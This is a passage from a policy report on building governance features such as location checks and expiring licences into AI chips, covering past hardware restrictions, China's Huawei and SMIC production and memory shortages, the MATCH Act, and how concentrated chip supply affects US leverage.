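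The programme proved that the technology could work in ordinary servers, but not that customers wanted it. TechRadar reports that cloud companies refused to pay for functions already in their chips. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that Intel left On Demand out of its next generation, Xeon 6. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025. It made no formal announcement and published no sales figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the failure was due to price, bad publicity or a lack of interest in the functions.

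### What the cases suggest for AI chips

| Restriction | Who wanted it | Who made the chips | Buyers' alternatives | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver limits | Governments, through export rules | Many companies in many countries | Licensed unlimited receivers; software receivers | More than 30 years so far |
| Clipper | US government, without a mandate | VLSI Technology | Hundreds of other encryption products | 1993 to about 1997 |
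| Mining limiter | Nvidia | Samsung | Older Nvidia cards; AMD cards | 20 months; mostly defeated after 15 |
| Intel On Demand | Intel | Intel | AMD processors | About three years |

Having few manufacturers was neither necessary nor sufficient for a restriction to succeed. The receiver limits spread through an industry with many manufacturers because the export rules applied to all of them and most customers lost nothing. Only one foundry made the Clipper chip, but it still failed because buyers could use something else.

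Concentration should help more with AI chips, because it also leaves buyers with fewer alternatives. A competitor to Nvidia needs years of design work and capacity at one of the few fabs that can make its chips, whereas a few programmers could write an encryption product in months and anyone could copy it for free. The warning that defeated Clipper therefore applies less to AI chips at present, but export limits can create competitors. A government advisory committee found in 1998 that export limits on encryption had helped companies in Germany, Switzerland, Israel and other countries build their own skills.

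The receiver limits also support CNAS's proposal to encourage governance features through easier exports instead of a mandate. This incentive should work best for location checks, which an honest cloud company would hardly notice, though they depend on an outside server. Expiring licences are more like Clipper, because the owner has to trust whoever holds the keys. The 1996 bargain is a warning that if BIS relaxed its export rules in return for a promise to add a feature later, designers could take the benefit and delay the work.

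The biggest difference between AI chips and navigation receivers is that owners of AI chips could gain much more by removing a restriction. Hardly any phone owner needs navigation to work at 1,000 knots, so few have a reason to remove that limit. A smuggled AI chip is worth about $36,000, roughly 100 times the official price of an RTX 3060, and one smuggler may have thousands of them. Some buyers could also get help from a government with its own chip laboratories, help that cryptocurrency miners did not have.

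Once someone had found a way around the mining limiter or Clipper, other people could use it on every similar device. NiceHash's programmers, for example, had to defeat the limiter only once. Designers of governance features would need to avoid this weakness, which a firmware licence could also have. Nvidia's mistaken driver shows that signatures don't protect against errors by the company that signs. If the driver had stopped working after a month, the mistake would have done much less damage.

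A restriction on AI chips would also have to last longer, because Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips stay useful for the most advanced training for about three to four years. If attackers defeated a firmware licence as quickly as miners defeated Nvidia's limiter, it would work for less than half that time.

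## China's own chip production and its response to US hardware rules

Clipper's buyers could easily choose another product. For AI chips, the main alternative to American products is Huawei's Ascend, and US law can't require governance features in it. Huawei designs the chips and SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes most of the new ones. In late 2026 the two companies could not meet demand even inside China, mainly because the country makes very little high-bandwidth memory.

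### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its most advanced chips with ASML's older DUV machines. Because a single DUV exposure cannot place lines close enough together, SMIC splits one layer's pattern across several masks and exposes the wafer several times, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time, and a slight misalignment between exposures can ruin a die.

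SMIC's best process in mass production is N+3. According to the research group Epoch AI, it fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process, N+4, should fit about 20% more. SMIC will probably not get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade, while TSMC plans to bring 1.6-nanometre and 1.4-nanometre processes into production by 2029.

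SMIC does not publish its yields, meaning the share of dies that work. Yield is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is:

Y = e^(−AD)

Here A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. If we assume that 70% of those dies worked, D would be about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

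The same formula suggests why Huawei moved to smaller dies. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of them came from TSMC through the front company Sophgo. Huawei relies much more on SMIC for the new Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. With 0.26 defects per square centimetre, about 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones.

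Low yields raise Huawei's costs, but SMIC can probably still make enough dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer holds about 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's. At a 35% yield, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would need about 5,000 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity.

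A Chinese EUV machine would remove much of the need for multipatterning. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects China's advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips, although China has the advantage of knowing which approach works.

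In the meantime, Huawei plans to stack one logic die on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and does not expect to use the technique in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both dies have to work. At the phone processor's assumed 70% yield, about half of the two-die stacks would work, but with 800-square-millimetre dies only about 1% would. China can still import most of the bonding machines it needs, since US export controls do not cover them.

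### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Ascend production more than SMIC does. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, and a smaller company, XMC, only recently began to increase their HBM output. Chinese firms prepared for the US controls on HBM by buying about 13 million stacks from foreign suppliers in late 2024. Huawei used much of that stock in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026.

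The group estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Only 16% of them would use Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

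The smuggling figures are speculative, because analysts inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory.

Huawei designed the 950PR around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When a model processes a prompt, the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches, so slower memory does little harm. Fast memory matters much more when the model generates its answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory over and over. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing prompts and saves its HBM for the 950DT, which generates answers.

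CXMT should have much more HBM to sell by 2028. Epoch AI uses forecasts that the company will go from making 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia's supply of usable HBM would then be 11 times what Huawei gets from Chinese makers, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's chips are also improving, and by 2028 they should do about nine times as much computation per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. Nvidia's overall lead in computing power would therefore shrink only from about 200 times to about 100 times. Huawei can do better if it finds foreign memory or designs more chips that work without HBM.

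### China's share of AI computing power

To compare chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly half an H100. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's output would then be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if Huawei's is at the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval and Nvidia's is at the bottom.

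A reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power production in 2026 is 3% to 5%. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that China produces, which would bring the Chinese total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That would be 4.6% of world output if Nvidia were the only other producer, or about 3% if Nvidia made two-thirds of the output outside China and Google, Amazon, AMD and others made the rest. Using Huawei's highest figure would raise China's share to about 7%. Around two-fifths of Huawei's output depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

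The share could grow after 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

These figures cover only the chips made in a year. Chinese companies also get computing power from Nvidia chips that they imported legally, smuggled or rented abroad. Smugglers are thought to have brought in 450,000 chips during 2024 and 2025. If each matched an H100, together they would provide about half as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026.

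Satellite images provide a separate check on how many Ascends are running. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. It estimates how much power the computers could draw from the number and size of the cooling units, then uses Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips are probably inside. The estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

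Horinger is still big enough for a very large training run. If each H100-equivalent did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the site would reach 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, in about 36 days. It would probably take longer, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently than Nvidia's does.

### Running and training models on Ascends

Huawei's chips are already useful for running finished models. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. DeepSeek did not give a percentage, and V4.1 Flash is only one of its models.

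Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to exchange data for weeks without serious faults. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI reports that they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* has since described Chinese chips as beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and DeepSeek's use of Huawei hardware.

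Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 system, due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, but data crossing Huawei's system passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei's system therefore works best when software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, though it should improve as more Chinese developers use it and report its faults.

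### The H20 dispute and Nvidia's sales in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The US government had allowed H20 sales to resume two weeks earlier. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Those functions were the subject of the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced about two months earlier. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

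The regulator published no technical evidence, but its suspicion is hard to disprove because outsiders cannot inspect most of Nvidia's firmware. Chinese customers have to trust that no future update will add a tracking function, even though Congress could order Nvidia to write one.

Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. The officials' public accusation had concerned only the H20, so the order against a second chip suggests that they also wanted to create demand for Chinese chips.

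The H200 was more attractive, with about twice the arithmetic speed of the Ascend 950DT. The United States made licensed sales possible in January 2026. Reuters reported that month that Chinese officials had told customs agents to keep H200s out. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand.

Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that licences granted in May for H200 sales in China drew little interest, and that these sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter, according to Faisal.

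Chinese developers gave up a lot of computing power by not buying H200s. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, 3 million of them in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Distrust of American hardware may partly explain why developers didn't buy the chips, since each licensed chip had to pass through an American laboratory for testing. But the 25% tariff, the limits on quantity and Beijing's wish to support Huawei also discouraged sales, and the public record does not show which mattered most.

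### Whether mandates speed up substitution

Critics of governance features argue that a mandate would push China to replace American chips sooner. They reason that Chinese companies have little reason to struggle with Huawei's software as long as imported chips are good enough, but that each new restriction makes imports less attractive, until switching is cheaper. In their view, the United States would lose customers and leverage with any restriction beyond that point, and would gain nothing more to control.

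Events since 2025 partly support this argument. The regulator used an American bill as grounds for its complaint before the bill had passed, so even a proposal can give Beijing a reason to steer buyers to Huawei. Roll Call reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia and AMD similarly told Congress in September 2026 that even the impression of US government control over American technology was harmful. More customers would also help Huawei find and fix the faults in its software.

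China began pursuing chip self-sufficiency long before these proposals, however. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the United States restricted AI chip exports. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described China's approach to AI as "full-stack", from chips to finished applications. Beijing would probably have kept funding this effort even without a US mandate.

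A mandate also cannot give Huawei the memory and machines it lacks. If every Chinese developer rejected Nvidia tomorrow, Huawei could not make many more Ascends in 2027, because its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be the same. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company had already postponed sales abroad because it did not have enough chips. Extra demand would help Huawei's software and long-term investment more than its output over the next two years.

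Buyers in other countries may one day choose between Nvidia and Huawei, and the better choice would depend on how they use the chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. For work limited by arithmetic, such as most training, a location check would have to reduce the B300's value to a buyer by 70% before the Ascend became the better purchase. For writing long answers, where memory speed matters more, the two chips offer about the same value per dollar, so a much smaller objection to the location check could lead a buyer to choose the Ascend.

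A location check would give Chinese buyers of licensed chips one more reason for distrust, but the ban on Nvidia's best chips already gives them a much stronger reason to switch to Chinese ones. An off switch, such as a licence that the US government could refuse to renew, would be more serious because a company could lose the use of chips it had already paid for. The claim that mandates speed up the switch to Chinese chips is therefore weak for location checks in the next few years and stronger for off switches, particularly if Chinese memory production grows as planned after 2028.

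### The MATCH Act

If equipment is what limits China's chip production, the United States can slow it more by restricting chipmaking machines than by changing the rules for chips. The MATCH Act, one of the three chip measures planned for the defence bill, aims to do this. The Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls but still let ASML and Tokyo Electron service machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in those fabs.

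The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced in April by Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and three other senators, set out the following steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the machines and the Chinese fabs that the Act covers. They also begin talks with allied countries that make such machines.
2. Within 150 days, Commerce bans sales of the listed American machines to anywhere in China, with an exception for existing fabs that belong to foreign companies.
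3. By the same deadline, the two departments certify whether each ally has adopted equivalent controls. They may extend this once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that is making verifiable progress.
4. If an ally has not done so, Commerce applies American controls to that country's machines, parts and servicing.

The last step would rely on the foreign direct product rule and on any American content in a machine, however small. Commerce could lift its own controls once the ally adopted similar ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its controls.

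If the president signed the April text on 31 December 2026, the allies would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. However, negotiators have softened the rules on servicing. The April bill effectively banned servicing machines in the listed fabs, because it required a licence and told Commerce to refuse it. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that companies such as ASML would now need American permission instead. The effect would depend on how often Commerce granted permission, and an administration that wanted a trade deal with Beijing could grant it often.

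ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* considers the restrictions on servicing the most important part of the Act, because machines need constant calibration and new parts. The Act also covers CXMT, so it could slow China's memory production as well as production at SMIC. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, argues that without servicing, the machines behind Huawei's chips could become obsolete within a few years. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines might stop working within a year.

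A complete halt that soon looks unlikely, because most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could go to work for the fabs directly. Parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers that produce the light in a DUV machine. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton supply these, though a Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to take over. Chinese etching and deposition machines are already nearly good enough for advanced chips. China has no lithography machine comparable to ASML's, so ChinaTalk concludes that losing ASML's machines could stop China's advanced chipmaking for some years.

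凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that ASML has repeatedly criticised the MATCH Act and argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese machines. ASML has a financial interest, since China provides about a fifth of its revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the potential lost sales at up to $9 billion. But ASML's argument is more convincing than the similar one about AI chips, because a fab that cannot keep its ASML machines running has to try Chinese ones, even if they are slower and less reliable.

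It was uncertain whether the Act would be included in the defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, quotes Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, as saying that the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until the next year. The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week to argue against the Act. A delay would give Chinese fabs more time to buy machines and spare parts, as they did before the Dutch controls of 2023 and the American memory controls of 2024.

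## How concentrating or dispersing fabs changes the leverage

The MATCH Act would use China's dependence on ASML's machines to slow Chinese chip production. Farrell and Newman (2019) describe this kind of power more generally in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that global business networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because the busiest suppliers have lower costs, learn faster and attract still more customers. Companies create the hubs for profit, but a government with authority over one can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

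TSMC is a hub in both respects. The United States used it as a chokepoint against Huawei in 2020, and its order records cover almost every advanced AI chip. The records help only if someone checks them, as the Sophgo case showed.

Farrell and Newman find that to use a hub as leverage, a government needs both authority over it and a law or agency that lets the government give it orders. Working with its allies, the United States could get information from SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, and have it cut countries off. The United States also had authority over many of the companies that run the internet and used that authority for surveillance, but it had no comparable way to make those companies exclude anyone. The European Union had authority over SWIFT but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could act only when all its members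 agreed.

Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has so many sellers that no government controls supply from a single point. AI chips are much closer to SWIFT than to oil, but new fabs could change that, depending on who builds them and where.

### Inputs that every AI chip needs

An AI chip needs a design, lithography and memory, and extra memory cannot make up for a missing lithography machine. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) models the damage from a trade sanction as depending on how much a producer's inputs depend on one another and how easily buyers and sellers can find new trading partners. A fab that loses access to EUV machines is vulnerable on both counts, since it can't print its best chips without them and has no other seller to buy them from.

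Any government that controls a needed input could therefore act alone to impose a condition on everyone who uses it. The Netherlands could license the export of an EUV machine only if the fab's owner promised not to make large AI chips without an approved governance feature. South Korea could set a similar condition on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the United States on chip design software.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated the supply of each input is. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500.

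| Input | Index |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |

Akimitsu also finds that a higher price for one of these inputs would barely change the cost of the final product, because each is a small part of it. The danger is losing the input altogether. A government that wanted a governance feature would therefore gain little leverage by taxing EUV machines, but could gain a lot by refusing to license them.

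Memory might be a better tool than lithography in one way. ASML sells a machine once and then supplies only parts and servicing, while a memory company ships new stacks for every GPU. Its government could therefore review the condition with each order. But South Korea could not impose the condition alone, because Micron is American.

The government also has to be willing to carry out its threat. If the Netherlands stopped selling machines to TSMC, ASML would lose a major customer and Dutch companies would soon be short of chips. A threat to the whole industry is therefore harder to believe than a condition on one new fab.

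China also controls inputs needed to make chips, such as gallium and rare earths, and could respond to an American mandate by withholding them. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that the United States now has to defend itself against other powers that have their own chokepoints. Akimitsu finds that supply is concentrated because of where countries built refineries, not where the minerals are, so other countries could build refineries too, and the threat should weaken over time.

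### Producers that can replace one another

Foundries work differently because one can replace another. If Samsung can make the same kind of chip as TSMC, a designer that doesn't want a governance feature can use whichever foundry doesn't require it, so both have to. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) makes the stronger claim that nobody holds a chokepoint when buyers can get an input through several channels.

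Suppose that each of several equal-sized producers has a 90% chance of complying with a mandate, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all n of them comply is 0.9ⁿ:

| Producers | Chance that all comply | Chance that none comply | Average share of chips with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 6 | 53% | 0.0001% | 90% |

Adding producers makes both complete success and complete failure less likely. With one producer, either every new chip has the feature or none does. With six, some chips will almost certainly have it, but the chance that they all do is only slightly better than even.

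A regulator using location checks against smuggling might accept that some chips lack them, because smugglers would still have fewer chips to choose from. Such exceptions matter more for a limit on training, since a developer needs only one large cluster of chips without the limit to avoid it.

In reality, the decisions are not independent. TSMC and Intel both have fabs in Arizona, under the same government, and would probably comply or refuse together, so it is better to count governments than fabs. Ten fabs in one country might still have about a 90% chance of all complying, while one fab in each of three countries would have a 73% chance, unless the governments coordinated.

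Nuclear export controls show that coordination among governments can make up for a lot of dispersal among suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that between 6 and 59 companies make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. If 59 companies decided independently, the chance that all of them complied would be 0.2%. Governments have nevertheless maintained nuclear export controls for decades by agreeing on common rules.

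### How large an alternative has to be

A country that objects to American governance features can weaken American leverage with a supplier smaller than Nvidia. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that power rises steeply as a country approaches complete control of an input. A government that controls 95% of the supply can demand almost anything, but at 85% its targets have real alternatives. Most of the loss of power occurs as a rival grows from 1% of the market to 10%.

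Fishman similarly argues in Foreign Affairs that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, and puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85%. That share would give Nvidia alone only moderate power on the economists' scale. But most of its large competitors are also American, so Washington controls more of the supply than Nvidia does.

The economists' main example is finance, and the thresholds may be different for chips. A payment system can take on new customers quickly, but a chipmaker with 10% of the market would need years to add enough fab capacity to supply everyone who wants to leave Nvidia. A 10% share would still be plenty for one medium-sized country. Huawei's expected output for 2026 could fill more than ten data centres the size of its Horinger site.

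### Coverage of new chips

Among the chips made in a given period, a feature's coverage is:

C = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

Here s is each producer's share of the new computing power, and c is the fraction of its output that has the feature. Since the designer decides what goes into a chip, s should normally be the designer's share, not the foundry's.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives estimates for the last quarter of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

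| Designer | Computing power shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia's share is lower than in Fishman's figure, probably because these estimates include chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres. The estimates leave out smaller designers, so the true shares would all be slightly lower.

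If only Nvidia put a feature in its chips, coverage would be about 66%. If all four American companies did, it would be 97%. But the Chip Security Act applies only to chips abroad, so if half of the four companies' output stayed in the United States without the feature, coverage would fall to about 49%.

Moving production from Hsinchu to Phoenix would not change these numbers, because Nvidia's share and compliance would stay the same. A move affects coverage only if it changes whether the designer complies or whether the foundry refuses designs without the feature.

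Even high coverage may not prevent a large training run. Horinger has less than 0.4% of the computing power that Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026, but it could exceed ten times the EU threshold in about five weeks.

### Coverage of all the chips in use

A feature in new chips takes time to spread through the world's data centres. Suppose that total computing power grows by a factor of g each year, and that from some date every new chip has the feature. After t years, the older chips make up 1/gᵗ of the total, so coverage is:

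C = 1 − g^(−t)

Current estimates of g range from 2.5 to 3. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the total would eventually grow at the same rate.

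| Years after every new chip has the feature | Total doubles each year | Total grows 2.5 times | Total triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 84% | 89% |
| 3 | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 | 94% | 97% | 99% |

The formula ignores chip retirements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* considers their effect on the total small, and counting them would raise coverage slightly because owners usually retire their oldest chips first. The formula also assumes that every new chip has the feature, which is a bigger problem. If producers that left the feature out made 15% of new chips, coverage could never pass 85%. Designers also keep selling older models for a year or more after releasing a new one, which would delay the start of coverage.

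If the total grew 2.5 times a year for four years, older chips without the feature would fall to less than 3% of it, but their owners could still do as much computing with them as on the first day.

At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, chips sold in the past two years provide 84% of the world's AI computing power. If Nvidia supplied about 65% of that, its recent chips would account for roughly 55% of the total. Nearly all of these chips are recent enough to sign messages, so a firmware location check could in principle cover more than half of the total without new chips, provided the owners installed it.

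### Four kinds of dispersal

| Where new capacity goes | US leverage | Other governments' leverage |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC builds in the United States | Rises, mostly for inspections and in a crisis | Taiwan's falls |
| Allied companies catch up with TSMC | Falls somewhat | South Korea's and Japan's rise; Taiwan's falls |
| Fabs open in non-aligned states | Strong before the machines arrive, then weaker | The host's rises |
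| Fabs expand in a rival state | Falls, especially over buyers in other countries | The rival's rises |

TSMC's move to Arizona adds less to American power than the size of the investment suggests. The US government could already regulate Nvidia, which designs the chips, and could use the foreign direct product rule to regulate TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. With a fab in Phoenix, American inspectors can count wafers or compare the masks with an approved design without Taiwan's permission. They probably can't supervise how keys are written to the chips until testing and packaging also move to the US.

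Fabs in Arizona also give the United States authority over chip production, but US chip rules cover only exports. Without new legislation, Washington would be in much the same position as it was with the internet, well placed to gather information but less able to block anyone.

When allied companies catch up, the effect on US leverage depends on whether they make chips or design them. If Samsung makes a chip for Tesla, the designer is still American, but a new European or Israeli designer would be harder for the US to reach. CSIS suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could attract customers who dislike American controls. It compares these customers to the governments of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or backed away from buying the F-35 fighter, partly over worries about US control through its software.

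CSIS estimates that designing a leading-edge AI chip costs more than $500 million, and projects more than $700 million for a 3-nanometre design. A leading-edge fab costs $20 billion or more, so new designers are likely to appear before new foundries. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a second designer adds little independence if it uses the same foundry, packaging line or memory supplier as the first.

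A concentrated foundry industry helps a mandate most here. If a French company designed an AI chip without a required feature and only TSMC could make it, TSMC could stop the project by refusing. If Samsung and Rapidus could make it too, the United States would need all three to refuse. The foreign direct product rule might apply to all three, but using it against a French product in a Japanese fab would anger two allies.

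Farrell and Newman consider such allies the most likely to build working alternatives, because they already control important parts of many networks. Clayton and his colleagues conclude that a dominant country can gain by credibly limiting its own demands, since others then have less reason to leave. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches is a partial limit of this kind, though it may not reassure foreign buyers much.

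No non-aligned state had a leading-edge fab in December 2026. The regions listed in the 2024 industry forecast for 2032 account for 97% of capacity, leaving 3% for everyone else. If a Gulf state or India wanted such a fab, the best time for the United States and the Netherlands to set conditions would be before the EUV machines shipped. They could ask the host to admit inspectors and to refuse designs without an approved governance feature.

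Once the fab was running, its equipment suppliers could threaten only to withhold parts, servicing and further machines. A supplier's leverage also depends on how much its customers have stored and how long they need to find and test a replacement. A fab with two years of spare parts could ignore the threat for some time while its government asked China for help.

The United States already has almost no leverage over the design of chips that SMIC makes for Huawei, so more Chinese fabs would matter mainly by giving other countries another supplier. That effect depends less on Huawei's share of world production than on how much it is willing to export, which was very little in 2026.

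In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger estimate that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying their sources of a few key inputs. A government could do this by buying some Huawei Ascend chips for its most sensitive work and Nvidia chips for the rest. The threat of losing American chips would then worry it less, so it could refuse an off switch without giving up those chips completely.

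### Taiwan's interests and the effect of a war

Taiwan has its own reasons to keep the best fabs at home. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their chips makes China less likely to attack and other countries more likely to help if it does, an idea known as the "silicon shield". *Hosting is not capturing* argues that whoever holds a hub will resist its customers' attempts to diversify. Taiwan's law against taking TSMC's newest process abroad is an example.

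The shield is hard to test, because nobody can tell which attacks it has prevented. American export controls may have weakened it. China can no longer buy TSMC's best AI chips legally, so it would lose less than before if the fabs stopped.

Taiwan has little reason to oppose a location check in Nvidia's chips, since Nvidia would do most of the work. It might object more to a rule that made TSMC turn customers away. It could offer to enforce such a rule in return for military support or lower tariffs, but the offer will be worth less once other foundries can make the same chips.

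A war or blockade would damage any governance programme, whatever Taiwan had agreed to. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and its fabs need foreign chemicals and parts. If the disruption came before Fab 2 opens in Arizona, all of TSMC's 3-nanometre production would stop, and the Blackwell dies from Fab 1 could not be packaged.

Suppose that total computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and that every chip made in the past year has a governance feature. Those chips would provide 60% of all computing power. If a blockade then cut new production by nine-tenths for a year, the share with the feature would rise to only 65%, compared with 84% without the blockade. If the feature had not yet reached production when the blockade began, almost every chip in the world would lack it for as long as the shortage lasted.

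If China's share of new computing power had been 4% and production everywhere else fell by nine-tenths, its share would rise to about 29%. If China also lost the two-fifths of its output that depends on foreign memory, its share would still be 20%. These figures are probably too high because they exclude any war damage to Chinese fabs and any interruption to their other supplies. Capturing TSMC's fabs would not help China much at first, because the foreign companies that service the machines would presumably have stopped doing so.

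The United States and South Korea would have most of the remaining advanced fabs outside China, and buyers would have few alternatives. That would in theory give the two governments great leverage, but they would be desperate for chips and unlikely to delay production by redesigning them. They could still require firmware features, and might want to, because a shortage would make smuggling far more profitable.

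Fabs in Arizona would be most valuable in this situation, but only once the planned packaging plants there had opened.

### Whether the window is closing

Ansari argues that governments have limited time to build governance features into chips. He estimates that today's concentration of chip manufacturing will end in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. Given the development times he cites for on-chip meters, a programme that began in December 2026 would finish in mid-2032 at the earliest, about when the concentration would end in the pessimistic scenario.

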